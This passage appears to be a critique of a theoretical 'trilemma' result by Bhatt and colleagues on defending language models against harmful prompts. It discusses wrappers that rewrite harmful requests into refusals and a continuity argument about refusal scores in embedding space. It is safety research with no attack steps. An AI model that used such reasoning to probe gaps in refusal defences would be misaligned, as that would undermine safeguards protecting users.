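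This restriction is much weaker than the name "trilemma" suggests. A wrapper that replaces every harmful request with an instruction to refuse merges thousands of prompts into one, as its developers intend. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a complete defence works by merging prompts. A system must therefore log or inspect attacks before the wrapper rewrites them. The finite result also doesn't show how to identify every unsafe prompt correctly, which is the hard part.

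Neither result applies to adversarial training, which changes the model instead of the prompt. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude it. But a related argument applies to a trained model's refusal score in embedding space. If the score is continuous, above zero for the bomb question and below zero for the comb question, it must equal zero at some point between their embeddings. That point almost certainly matches no text, so it does not rule out a model that handles both questions correctly.
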